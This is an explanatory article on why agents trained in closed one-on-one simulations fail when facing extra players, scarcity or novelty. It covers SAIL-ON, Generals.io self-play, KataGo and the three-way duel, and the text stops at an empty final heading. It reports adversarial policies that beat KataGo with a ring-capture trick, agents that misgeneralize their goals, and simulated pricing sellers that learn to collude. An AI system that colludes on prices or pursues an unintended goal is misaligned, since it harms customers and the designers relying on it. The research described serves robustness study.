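# Agents trained in one-on-one simulations, and the actors and limits their training left out

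## What a closed simulation fixes and what it leaves out

In a closed simulation, the designers fix the actors, actions, resources and goals before training begins and never change them afterwards. An actor is any party whose choices affect the outcome, whether an opponent, an ally, a neutral party or a bystander. Many strong game-playing and air-combat programs learned in closed simulations, usually with two sides and with supplies that were unlimited or the same every time. These programs can be extremely good at what they practised, but that doesn't show how they will behave when another party appears or supplies run short.

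Suppose an agent has learned to fight duels in a simple shooting game, with one opponent, one map and full ammunition at every start. It wins nearly all of them. Someone then puts it on a map with a second rival and gives it half the ammunition. Its aim is still as good, but it probably shoots as freely as before, because wasting shots had no penalty in training. It also probably attacks whichever rival it sees first, because it never had a reason to wait while two others fought.

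*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) tested an agent that won 991 of 1,000 ordinary games of ViZDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter Doom. When the agent lost an ammunition clip every 40 turns, it won 46.0% of its games. It won 52.6% when it lost one health point every seven turns, and none when every rotation swung it an extra 15 degrees to the left. Every game had four enemies, so the results bear on limited supplies but not on extra rivals. The agent had also practised on only 100 games, and one with more training might have done better.

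### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (what is in view, how much health it has left), takes an action, and gets a reward, which is just a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essence as

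V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the state of the world at each step, a is the action, R is the reward, and E is an average over the runs that the policy can produce in the simulator. A situation that never comes up in the simulator adds nothing to that average, so training doesn't favour any particular behaviour there. If ammunition never runs out, for example, a policy that conserves it and one that wastes it earn the same reward for the same kills, and the agent has no incentive to conserve it.

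When several agents act in one world, the usual model is a stochastic game. *Game theorists* tend to say "player" where machine-learning researchers say "agent", as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, but the object is the same. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) defines it as a tuple:

(n, S, A₁…Aₙ, T, R₁…Rₙ)

The first entry, n, is the number of players. S is the set of states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i. The transition function T takes a state and one action from every player and gives the probability of each next state. Rᵢ is player i's reward. With n = 1, the definition reduces to a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem, and with only one state it reduces to a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors.

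The designer has to set n, the number of players, first because the rest of the tuple depends on it. If each player in the shooting game has eight actions, as the ViZDoom agent does, two players can produce 64 combinations at each step, and the transition function T needs a value for every one. Three players can produce 512, and a T written for two has no value for any of them. The state also has to grow to hold the new player's position and health. Adding a player therefore creates a different game from the one the agent learned. Programmers can reserve empty slots for extra players, but they have to choose the maximum in advance, and the agent learns nothing from the slots unless training sometimes fills them.

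Formally, an ammunition shortage is a smaller change. If the simulator counts ammunition, "half a load" is already one of the states in S, and the agent may have reached it late in a long duel. If ammunition is unlimited, the state may not include a count.

### Two players, and copies of one

In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors played for a coin, whatever one side gains the others lose in total. A general-sum game has no such constraint. For example, two petrol stations might each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 13 and the other earns 2. Together they earn 20 when both prices are high, 12 when both are low and 15 when only one is low, so they share an interest in high prices even though they compete.

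A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move a third of the time at equilibrium. The petrol stations are in equilibrium when both charge low prices, because each earns more with the low price whatever the other does. Both would earn more if both charged high prices, so an equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone.

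Self-play is training in which the agent's opponents are copies of itself, current or past. Murphy's chess example shows how it works. Write the state as (x, y), with x for the learner's pieces and y for the opponent's. Swap the two, to get (y, x), and the same policy can play the other side. The learner can then treat its opponent as part of the scenery:

p(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π(aⱼ | ψ(s)) · p(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

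In the equation, ψ is the swap, π is the shared policy, and the sum runs over the replies aⱼ that the copy might make. The chance that the learner's move aᵢ leads to the next state s′ is an average over those replies. This turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem that standard methods can solve, but it also assumes that the learner has one opponent and that the opponent plays like the learner.

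Murphy reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, such as chess. In games with hidden information, like poker, or in general-sum games, self-play can cycle instead, as a player who always counters the last move would cycle through rock, paper and scissors. The protection that equilibrium play gives an agent in two-player zero-sum games is also lost when there is a third player. In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, so an agent that has only played such games has never had a reason to make deals or cooperate.

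### The SAIL-ON program and its eight levels

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a program around what this sort of training omits. Its solicitation, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), observed that AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, generated their training data with no change to inputs, outputs or rules. DARPA defined novelty as anything that violates a stated or unstated assumption about agents, their environment or how they interact. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the program ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams building agents and six building tests. The test worlds included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, ViZDoom and a separate military one.

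A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes them in full. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) works through all eight in a scenario where an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

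| Level | What is new | Example in the fighter-jet scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town or embassy nearby that nobody may fire on |
| Agents | Parties with goals, or their capacities | More launchers; an armed defender at the store; longer missile range |
| Actions | What an outside party can do | A launcher becomes mobile, or turns out to be a decoy |
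| Relations | Fixed relations between parties or things | A launcher stands closer to a no-fire site; a sensor sends no data |
| Interactions | How parties affect one another as they act | A launcher moves towards the jet; a sensor sends false data |
| Rules | Constraints on everyone | Combatants may fire only at certain times |
| Goals | What outside parties are trying to do | A launcher hunts the jet instead of guarding the store |
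| Events | Changes that no party's action directly causes | An enemy jet arrives halfway through |

(Holder and colleagues, who give the final version, call the sixth level "Environment".)

Four of these matter most for agents trained one-on-one, and they apply readily to commerce. A pricing agent that learned against a single rival shop could face a change in each. A third shop might open (agents), or the government might cap prices (rules). The rival might stop maximising profit and sell at a loss to win customers (goals). A late shipment might leave the shelves half empty (events).

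The hierarchy has no level for scarcity. Chadwick and colleagues put the number of warheads under agents and time limits under rules, while a steady drain like the ViZDoom ammunition loss most resembles the chess example that Holder and colleagues give for the sixth level, in which all pieces move forward one square every three turns. The hierarchy also splits third parties across levels. An extra launcher that is there from the start counts as an agent novelty, an enemy jet that arrives midway counts as an event, and the civilian town counts as an object to avoid hitting, although the people in it make their own choices. The levels are still useful, but a test that covers all eight can miss the combination of an additional party and scarcer resources.

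Chadwick and colleagues also describe how their agent fails. The launchers' missile range is constant during training. When the range grows, the agent flies its usual route and loses the jet. Because it doesn't detect the change, it keeps sending more aircraft and loses them too.

A change can also create an opportunity. Kejriwal and Thomas built the program's Monopoly simulator, and one example in their paper, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), is recolouring Boardwalk, the most expensive property. Players may build houses on a property only after buying every property of its colour. Once Boardwalk is the only one of its colour, its owner can build at once, but an agent that keeps saving for Park Place, which used to share that colour, misses the chance.

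### New players and new limits

A new player of a familiar kind, a new kind of player, and a familiar player under new limits require different things of an agent, though they are easy to lump together.

An agent trained against one enemy fighter may later face two of the same type. Neither can do anything the agent hasn't seen, but the agent must now deal with both, and they may have different plans. A pricing contest in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) also changed only the number of rivals. Eight algorithms, each a seller setting prices, competed in all 28 possible pairs and then all together in one market.

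An airliner crossing the battle area and a regulator who can fine the sellers both do or want things that no one in training did or wanted, and the agent may have no input that registers them. When only a limit changes, the parties stay the same. For example, the agent faces the same opponent, with the same moves, but has half the fuel.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) distinguishes changes to a world's dynamics from changes to the process that generates its starting scenarios. By that distinction, adding the second fighter changes the scenario, provided the simulator already allows for several. Adding the regulator changes the dynamics, since someone has to write fines into the rules. A shortage can change either the scenario, as when the agent starts with half the ammunition, or the dynamics,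 as when it loses a clip every 40 turns. Two experiments on "scarcity" may therefore test rather different things.

Whether a change is new also depends on the agent that encounters it. Molineaux and colleagues, however, define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what the agent has experienced, which lets them compare different agents on the same change. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to the agent. In its grid world, flipping the layout of the rooms disrupts an agent that assumes a particular map but may make no difference to one that navigates by distance sensors. Under this definition, a second rival is new only to an agent that has never faced two.

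### Closed training and closed testing

An agent that learns in a closed simulation and is then used elsewhere has gaps in its policy where the simulation left things out. If the agent learned elsewhere, as a language model does from a vast body of text, and is only tested in a closed simulation, the gaps are in the evidence about how it behaves. For example, a crisis game with two states can't show whether the model would handle a third state well. A poor score in such a test also doesn't show that the model's training was narrow.

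In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) give a notation that separates training contexts from the test context. An agent's measured performance depends on the context in which it learned, the contexts in which its rivals learned, and the context of the test. Much earlier work on pricing algorithms had made all three the same, and under those conditions two simulated sellers that train together learn to hold prices above the competitive level. When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired sellers from separate training runs, the collusion vanished, and further play did not restore it unless the sellers kept learning for many more rounds. Only the identity of the rival had changed, since the market still had two sellers of the same kind. Even this framework, built to compare training with testing, varies the context but keeps the number and kind of players fixed.

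SAIL-ON deliberately tested agents on more than they had been prepared for. Each trial began with ordinary games, and at a point hidden from the agent the evaluators introduced a change and kept it in place. One of the main scores divides the agent's performance after the change by a standard, non-adapting agent's performance before the change. If the ViZDoom shooter served as its own baseline, its score for the ammunition loss would be 46.0 / 99.1, or about 0.46. Holder and colleagues stress that the program kept the test builders apart from the agent builders, because someone who designs both the agent and the test has already anticipated the surprise.

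One Monopoly agent, in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), won 76.5% of its ordinary games against three scripted opponents, 28.9% under one hard set of changes, and 94.4% under a milder set of another type. In *NovPhy* (2023), Gamage, Pinto and colleagues tried 11 agents in an Angry Birds testbed that covers all eight levels. People did far better than any of the agents and typically adapted faster. These scores don't isolate the effect of closed training, because two of the first three teams that Kejriwal and Thomas evaluated used planning or probabilistic reasoning and no reinforcement learning. Holder and colleagues add that coping with a change did not depend directly on detecting it. Some agents carried on well without adapting because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed.

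## How self-play fits an agent to the opponents it trains against

Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid mostly hidden by fog. Each player starts with a single base, called a general, then spreads across the grid, builds up armies and tries to capture the other players' generals. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that beat the best human players at the one-on-one version. They used one of the simplest forms of self-play, in which the agent played every training game against the current version of itself.

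### The Generals.io training loop

On every turn the network receives 38 maps of the board. Some show the terrain and the agent's own troops. Others show which cells the opponent holds, how many troops stand on them, and where the agent last saw enemy troops that have since gone back into the fog. The network also receives the opponent's total land and army from the public scoreboard, and how both totals changed over the last 512 turns. All the enemy information describes a single opponent. If a second rival joined, programmers could add its troops to the existing enemy maps, but the network would then have no way to tell the two rivals apart or detect that they were fighting each other.

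The network uses these inputs to give a probability to every possible move. A move sends either half the troops on a cell, or all but one of them, to a neighbouring cell. The same network plays both sides, and each side sees only its own part of the board. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, with no reward for land or troops. If nobody has won after 2,048 turns, both get 0.

Training games last about 730 turns on average, so a single win or loss has to settle whether hundreds of moves were good or bad. To help with that, the network also predicts the result from each position. The advantage of a move is, roughly, how much better the game went afterwards than the network predicted. If the prediction was 0.2 and the agent went on to win, the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the agent lost, it is −1.2. Training then adjusts the network to increase

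J(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and A for the advantage. The ratio ρ is the move's probability under the adjusted network divided by its probability when the agent made it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is 0.2. If the agent gave a move a 10% chance and the move turned out well, training makes the move more likely, but the benefit stops growing at 12%, which discourages large changes in a single update. Researchers call this method proximal policy optimization (PPO).

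The updated network then plays itself in the next cycle. Straka and colleagues ran 512 games at once on each of four graphics processors (GPUs), for 512 turns per cycle, and trained the version they deployed for 38,000 cycles. That comes to about 40 billion turns in a week. They trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because many games are decided long before they end. They also started the two generals close together and moved them apart in stages, because a network that still plays at random almost never finds an enemy general on a full-size map.

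The agent then played on the public one-on-one ladder for two months in spring 2026. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two highest-rated humans, whose games the researchers kept counting until September, its records were 189–67 and 32–18. It had never played a human in training, so the skills it learned against itself carried over to many different opponents. Straka (2026) reports in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, that the agent has since slipped to second place. Other people are now building on the code.

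Stratego, a two-player board wargame with hidden pieces, has a similar history. DeepNash, the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), reached the top three on the Gravon gaming site. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that combined self-play with search during the game and played far better than the best humans, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Self-play now works very well and costs little for two-sided games like these.

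Generals.io also has a free-for-all mode, which the simulator supports. Straka and colleagues replayed 1,000 recorded free-for-all games with up to nine players, and the simulator matched the real game in every one. It runs four-player games at more than 18 million turns a second on one GPU, about half its speed for one-on-one games. But every learning result in their paper is for one-on-one play, and they leave the other modes to future work. The rules change in free-for-all games, where a player who captures a general takes over all of the victim's land and half of its army, and then has to face the remaining players. It is unknown how well the agent's habits would work in such a game.

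### The 2025 agent's all-out attacks

An earlier version had a narrower style. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, had a much slower simulator, so they first trained a network to imitate strong human players, using 16,320 recorded games, and then improved it by self-play. The improved agent won 68.8% of its games against the imitator, but it settled into one way of playing, gathering a large army and attacking.

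This worked surprisingly well on the ladder. According to Straka's walkthrough, the imitator ranked around 150th and the aggressive agent reached the top 100. Players who knew how to defend and patiently built up an advantage could still beat it. Straka describes the aggression as a local optimum. Attacking worked well enough that each update reinforced it, and the agent didn't explore enough to find slower strategies. Self-play contributed to the problem, because an agent that plays copies of an all-out attacker will rarely meet a patient defender.

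Straka and Schmid made two corrections. The first was an additional reward on every move, which they calculated from a score φ for how far ahead the agent was in land, army and castles (cells that produce troops):

r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here r is the ordinary win-or-loss reward, s is the position before the move and s′ is the position after it. If the agent goes from an even position (φ = 0) to a modest lead (φ = 0.2), it gets 0.2 at once, and it loses that 0.2 if it loses the lead. The agent gets feedback sooner, but the best strategies don't change, because the additions cancel out over a whole game, apart from a constant that depends on the starting position. With this reward, the agent won 71.9% of its games against the purely self-trained version.

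The second correction was to train the agent against a pool of its three most recent predecessors, as well as have it improve on them. The resulting agent beat the previous version in 70.2% of games. The final 2025 agent reached the top 25 on the ladder, but it won only about one game in ten against players in the top five.

The 2026 agent used neither correction, and Straka credits its success to the faster simulator, which gave it so much experience that a plain win-or-loss reward was enough. A controlled comparison partly supports this: agents with the additional reward led those without it by about 150 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) after a day of training on one GPU, but by only about 90 after two days. So at least some of the 2025 agent's narrowness came from limited training.

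The problem may persist to a small degree in the larger run. Straka and colleagues deployed an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 cycles. At the end of training, this average was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest network, enough to win about 55% of games between them. One reason they suggest is that the average keeps skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets in self-play. They didn't test that explanation separately, and the average may be stronger simply because averaging smooths out noise.

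### What the gradient leaves out

Situations that never come up in training drop out of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's parameters, just as they drop out of the average reward. Leaving out the clipping, the gradient is

∇J = Σ d(h) · Σ A(h, a) · ∇π(a | h)

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, d(h) is how often that history comes up in self-play, and π(a | h) is the probability of taking action a after it. The first sum runs over histories and the second over actions. If a history never comes up, d(h) is zero and its whole term disappears. It makes no difference whether the best action there would have been brilliant or the agent's actual choice disastrous, since both are multiplied by zero.

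Training still changes how the agent would behave in situations it never meets in training, because the network uses the same parameters everywhere. An update that improves its attacks on one opponent also changes what it would do with two opponents in view, and nothing in training tests whether that change is an improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two sets of parameters do equally well in training but can behave differently elsewhere. Which set training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network tends to learn and on chance, such as its random starting values. The resulting behaviour may be sensible, but it is arbitrary in the sense that it was not shaped by any reward for acting well in those situations.

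An agent has to learn when caution helps, as with any other behaviour, so it won't necessarily become careful when it meets something unfamiliar. The Generals.io network, for example, receives the turn number as an input, and its training games all stopped at turn 2,048. In a longer game, that number would be higher than any it had processed before. The network would run it through the same calculations and pick a move, even where a person might play safe. Its training included a bonus for keeping its choices varied, but only on turns that came up in training games.

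An agent that held back might not be safe either. In Generals.io, a player who waits too long loses land to one who expands. Caution means different things in different games, which is another reason it can't appear by default.

### Joint-policy correlation

Two agents that learn together can also become used to each other. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a simple measure of this, called joint-policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents separately, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. This is a form of cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners or opponents from separate training runs.

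Suppose there are three training runs, and each cell below gives the combined score of the two players, averaged over many games. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 32 | 22 | 18 |
| Player 1 from run B | 21 | 29 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run C | 20 | 20 | 29 |

The pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and their mean score, D, is 30. The mean score of the six mixed pairs, O, is 20. The proportional loss is then

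(D − O) / D = (30 − 20) / 30 ≈ 0.33

So a player loses about a third of the score, on average, when its partner comes from another run.

The real figures were close to this in the easiest version of a game called laser tag. Two agents move around a small maze, see only part of it, and score a point each time one hits the other twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, matched pairs scored 30.44 and mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where the agents could see less of their surroundings, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. The rules, map and number of players were the same as in training, and the new partner had learned by the same method.

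Mixed pairs lost almost nothing in two other games. They scored 0.3% less than matched pairs when the agents only had to gather apples, and 2.2% less when each agent had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues suppose this is because neither game requires coordination. An agent can collect apples in much the same way whoever else is there.

Each pair of these agents consisted of two networks that learned side by side, each treating the other as part of its surroundings, whereas the Generals.io agents were copies of one network. In both cases, an agent trains only against opponents that its own training run produces. The pricing algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues had the same limitation, and they stopped colluding when they met sellers from other runs.

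The measure uses the players' combined score, so it doesn't show which of the two did worse. It also works only in games where that total can vary. In a zero-sum game like one-on-one Generals.io, D and O would both be zero and the formula would be meaningless. Where the measure applies, it can show whether a remedy works. For example, training against a mixture of earlier policies cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

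### Unusual opponents in Dota 2 and Go

In games with a winner and a loser, a more natural test is to look for an opponent that can beat the agent. Human players did this informally in 2017, when OpenAI showed a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, a battle game that two teams of five normally play. The bot had learned by self-play and beat leading professionals, but when OpenAI let other people try it, some won with odd tactics. One was to get the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase the player around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. The later team version, OpenAI Five, still played a game with two sides, and it reached superhuman strength. It trained against a pool of past versions as well as its current self, and received many hand-designed rewards, as Straka and colleagues note.

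The best-documented case is KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by self-play and was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be hard to beat, since self-play should already have found and fixed any easily discovered weakness. Idealised self-play would even reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

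Researchers trained a second network, the adversary, to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary played many games against that copy and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but it couldn't see or change the network's parameters. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo moved without searching ahead, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

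With the rule in place, they trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

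The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, but the attack was easy to copy once found. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

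The program's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness.

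| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of that training | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
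| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates aren't strictly comparable, because a program that searches more positions is harder to beat. The defences did help. The new ring attack in the table almost stopped working when the nine-round defender searched more. However, another attacker, with more training, still won 42% of games against that defender at 65,536 positions per move. Any single known attack was easy to defend against, but Tseng and colleagues could not produce a defender that held up against an attacker trained to beat it. Most of those attackers found another kind of ring. People see little difference between the rings and can defend against all of them about equally well.

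Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer was vulnerable too, so the original type of network can't be the only cause. They suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness. A player whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in exactly the same way has little reason to explore, and may settle on a method of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. They haven't proved this, and they allow that the weakness could lie in deep learning more generally. Their explanation does fit a 2017 warning by Lanctot and colleagues that agents trained only against equilibrium opponents may not learn to handle parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches.

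In these attacks, the adversary made legal moves on an ordinary board, and only its way of playing was new. There was no third player, new rule or shortage. KataGo had years of excellent results before anyone found the weakness, so a high ranking is weak evidence that an agent is free of weaknesses. The same applies to the Generals.io agent, because Straka and colleagues don't report training an adversary against it. However, the top human knew the opponent was a bot, had 256 games to find a reliable trick, and still lost most of them.

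### A partner that was always right

Agents can also come to rely too much on a partner that helps them. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In many training games, a scripted expert visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it. The expert sometimes left partway through, and the agent then continued from memory.

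For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that went to the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following this partner despite losing reward, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have detected the losses, because its inputs included its recent rewards. It still moved around obstacles as skilfully as before.

The reward was correct throughout training, but the partner was never wrong, so "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" produced the same behaviour and reward. The gradient therefore couldn't favour one over the other. The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner, although it got no reward for following.

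Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. They contrast this with a simpler failure, in which they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. That lowered its score much less than following the bad partner did.

The same thing can happen when an opponent disappears. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples in a grid world where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields. One version trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In longer games, after the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples. A version trained on games of 100 steps had also trained without monsters around, and it switched to apples once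 they were gone.

More variety in training solved the problem in the monster game, and the developers of the sphere-following agent proposed a wider range of partners for the same reason. But it is hard to know in advance which constant features matter, because any training world has a great many. The researchers designed the monster game to produce the failure, whereas the sphere-following case turned up in an agent that others had built for a different purpose. Neither case is much evidence of how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring this by changing the constant features of a training world and counting how many changes lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal.

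## Why a third player changes the best strategy

In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, self-play comes with a mathematical guarantee, though KataGo's losses showed that a real program can fall well short of it. With a third player, the guarantee no longer holds, and even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose.

### The minimax guarantee

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. In a zero-sum game, the second player's winnings are −u(x, y). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

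max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, and the second player, who knows it, picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, the second player commits first. Both equal v, the value of the game. In a game with the same rules for both players, v is zero.

A player with an equilibrium strategy wins at least v on average against any opponent. An opponent who leaves the equilibrium for another strategy can't benefit, because at equilibrium nobody gains by switching. Any loss to the player would be an equal gain for the opponent, so the switch can't hurt the player either.

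In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games. Someone who randomly picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy. In more complicated games, opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium player comes out ahead. If two players work out different equilibria separately, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they meet. A program can therefore train only against copies of itself and still be safe against unfamiliar opponents. Designers of the superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker all aimed for an equilibrium rather than trying to exploit particular opponents. One-on-one Generals.io, where Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play, is also a two-player zero-sum game.

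The argument depends on the player's loss being the opponent's gain. With three players, the loss can go to somebody else.

### Two against one

Suppose three players each pick heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

If all three flip fair coins, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and in the majority half the time. The average result is

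¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0

Against two coin-flippers, heads and tails both earn 0 on average, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Independent coin-flipping is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which each player earns 0 on average.

If two of the players instead always match each other, using a coin flip that the third can't see, the third player is the odd one out half the time, whatever they choose. In the other rounds all three match, and the third player neither gains nor loses. Their average result is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 0 = −1 per round, and the partners gain ½ each. The third player's strategy was part of an equilibrium and hasn't changed, but it now loses, and no other way of choosing heads or tails would do better.

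The partners can beat a coin-flipper even without a secret signal. If both always choose heads, the coin-flipper still loses 1 per round. A player who noticed the pattern could also choose heads and stop losing, but an agent with a fixed strategy would keep losing.

The rules don't determine which two players will team up. Each of the three wants to be in the pair, and the one left out might win over a partner by offering a larger share of the gains. One-on-one training gives an agent no practice in judging such offers or in noticing that others have reached a deal.

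### The three-way duel

A third player can also change which individual move is best. The standard example is the truel, a three-way duel. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces it to a 1946 puzzle book. The contestants traditionally fire at each other's balloons, and the last one with a balloon wins.

Player A hits a third of the time, B two thirds of the time, and C always. They take turns firing in that order, and any player may fire into the ground instead of at a rival.

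It helps to start with an ordinary duel. Let f(x, y) be the chance that the player who fires first wins, where x is that player's hit rate and y is the other's. The first player either hits at once or, if both miss, starts again from the same position:

f(x, y) = x + (1 − x)(1 − y) · f(x, y), which gives f(x, y) = x / (x + y − xy)

In a duel, A is much less likely to win after missing on purpose. If A fires first and tries to hit B, A wins with probability 3/7, or about 43%. If A wastes the first shot, B must then miss for A to survive, which happens a third of the time, so A wins with probability 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

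With all three players standing, C will shoot at B, because A is the easier opponent to face afterwards. B therefore has to shoot at C. That leaves A with three choices:

| A's first shot | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| Into the ground | 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7% |
| At C, the best shot | 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 31.2% |
| At B, the second best | 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26.5% |

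If A fires into the ground, B shoots at C. If B hits, A duels B. If B misses, C eliminates B, and A duels C. A fires first in either duel, but gets only one shot at C, who never misses. If A hits B or C instead, the survivor fires first.

When A wastes the shot, A has a 39.7% chance of winning, the highest of the three, despite being the least accurate. B's chance is 38.1%, and C, the most accurate, has the lowest at 22.2%.

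*Truels, or the survival of the weakest* sets out that a player has three options while everyone is standing, but only one sensible option once a single rival remains. Training on duels would push the probability of firing into the ground towards zero, because doing so lowers the agent's chance of winning a duel. If the same agent then takes A's place against two rivals and picks its target at random, it wins 28.8% of the time, when it could win 39.7%. Its aim is just as good, but its training has removed the best move, which is to fire into the ground.

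A simple rule to hold fire whenever there are two rivals wouldn't fix the agent, because the weakest player sometimes does better by shooting at the strongest. If the three hit rates are 10%, 15% and 100%, the weakest player wins 14.9% of the time by wasting the first shot and 17.0% by firing at the strongest player. The middle player is then so unlikely to eliminate the strongest that the weakest does better by helping, a possibility that *Quantum two and three person duels* also raises. Ferguson's statement that the weakest player always fires into the ground until one rival is out is therefore too general.

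The order of firing matters too. In a version that Ferguson credits to the economist Martin Shubik, chance decides who fires next, and the weakest player should shoot at the strongest. With hit rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the players' chances of winning are 29.6%, 33.3% and 37.0% respectively. The weakest still does best, because the other two are better targets. An agent would have to learn such things from three-player games, since duels give no information about them.

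### Bystanders and kingmakers

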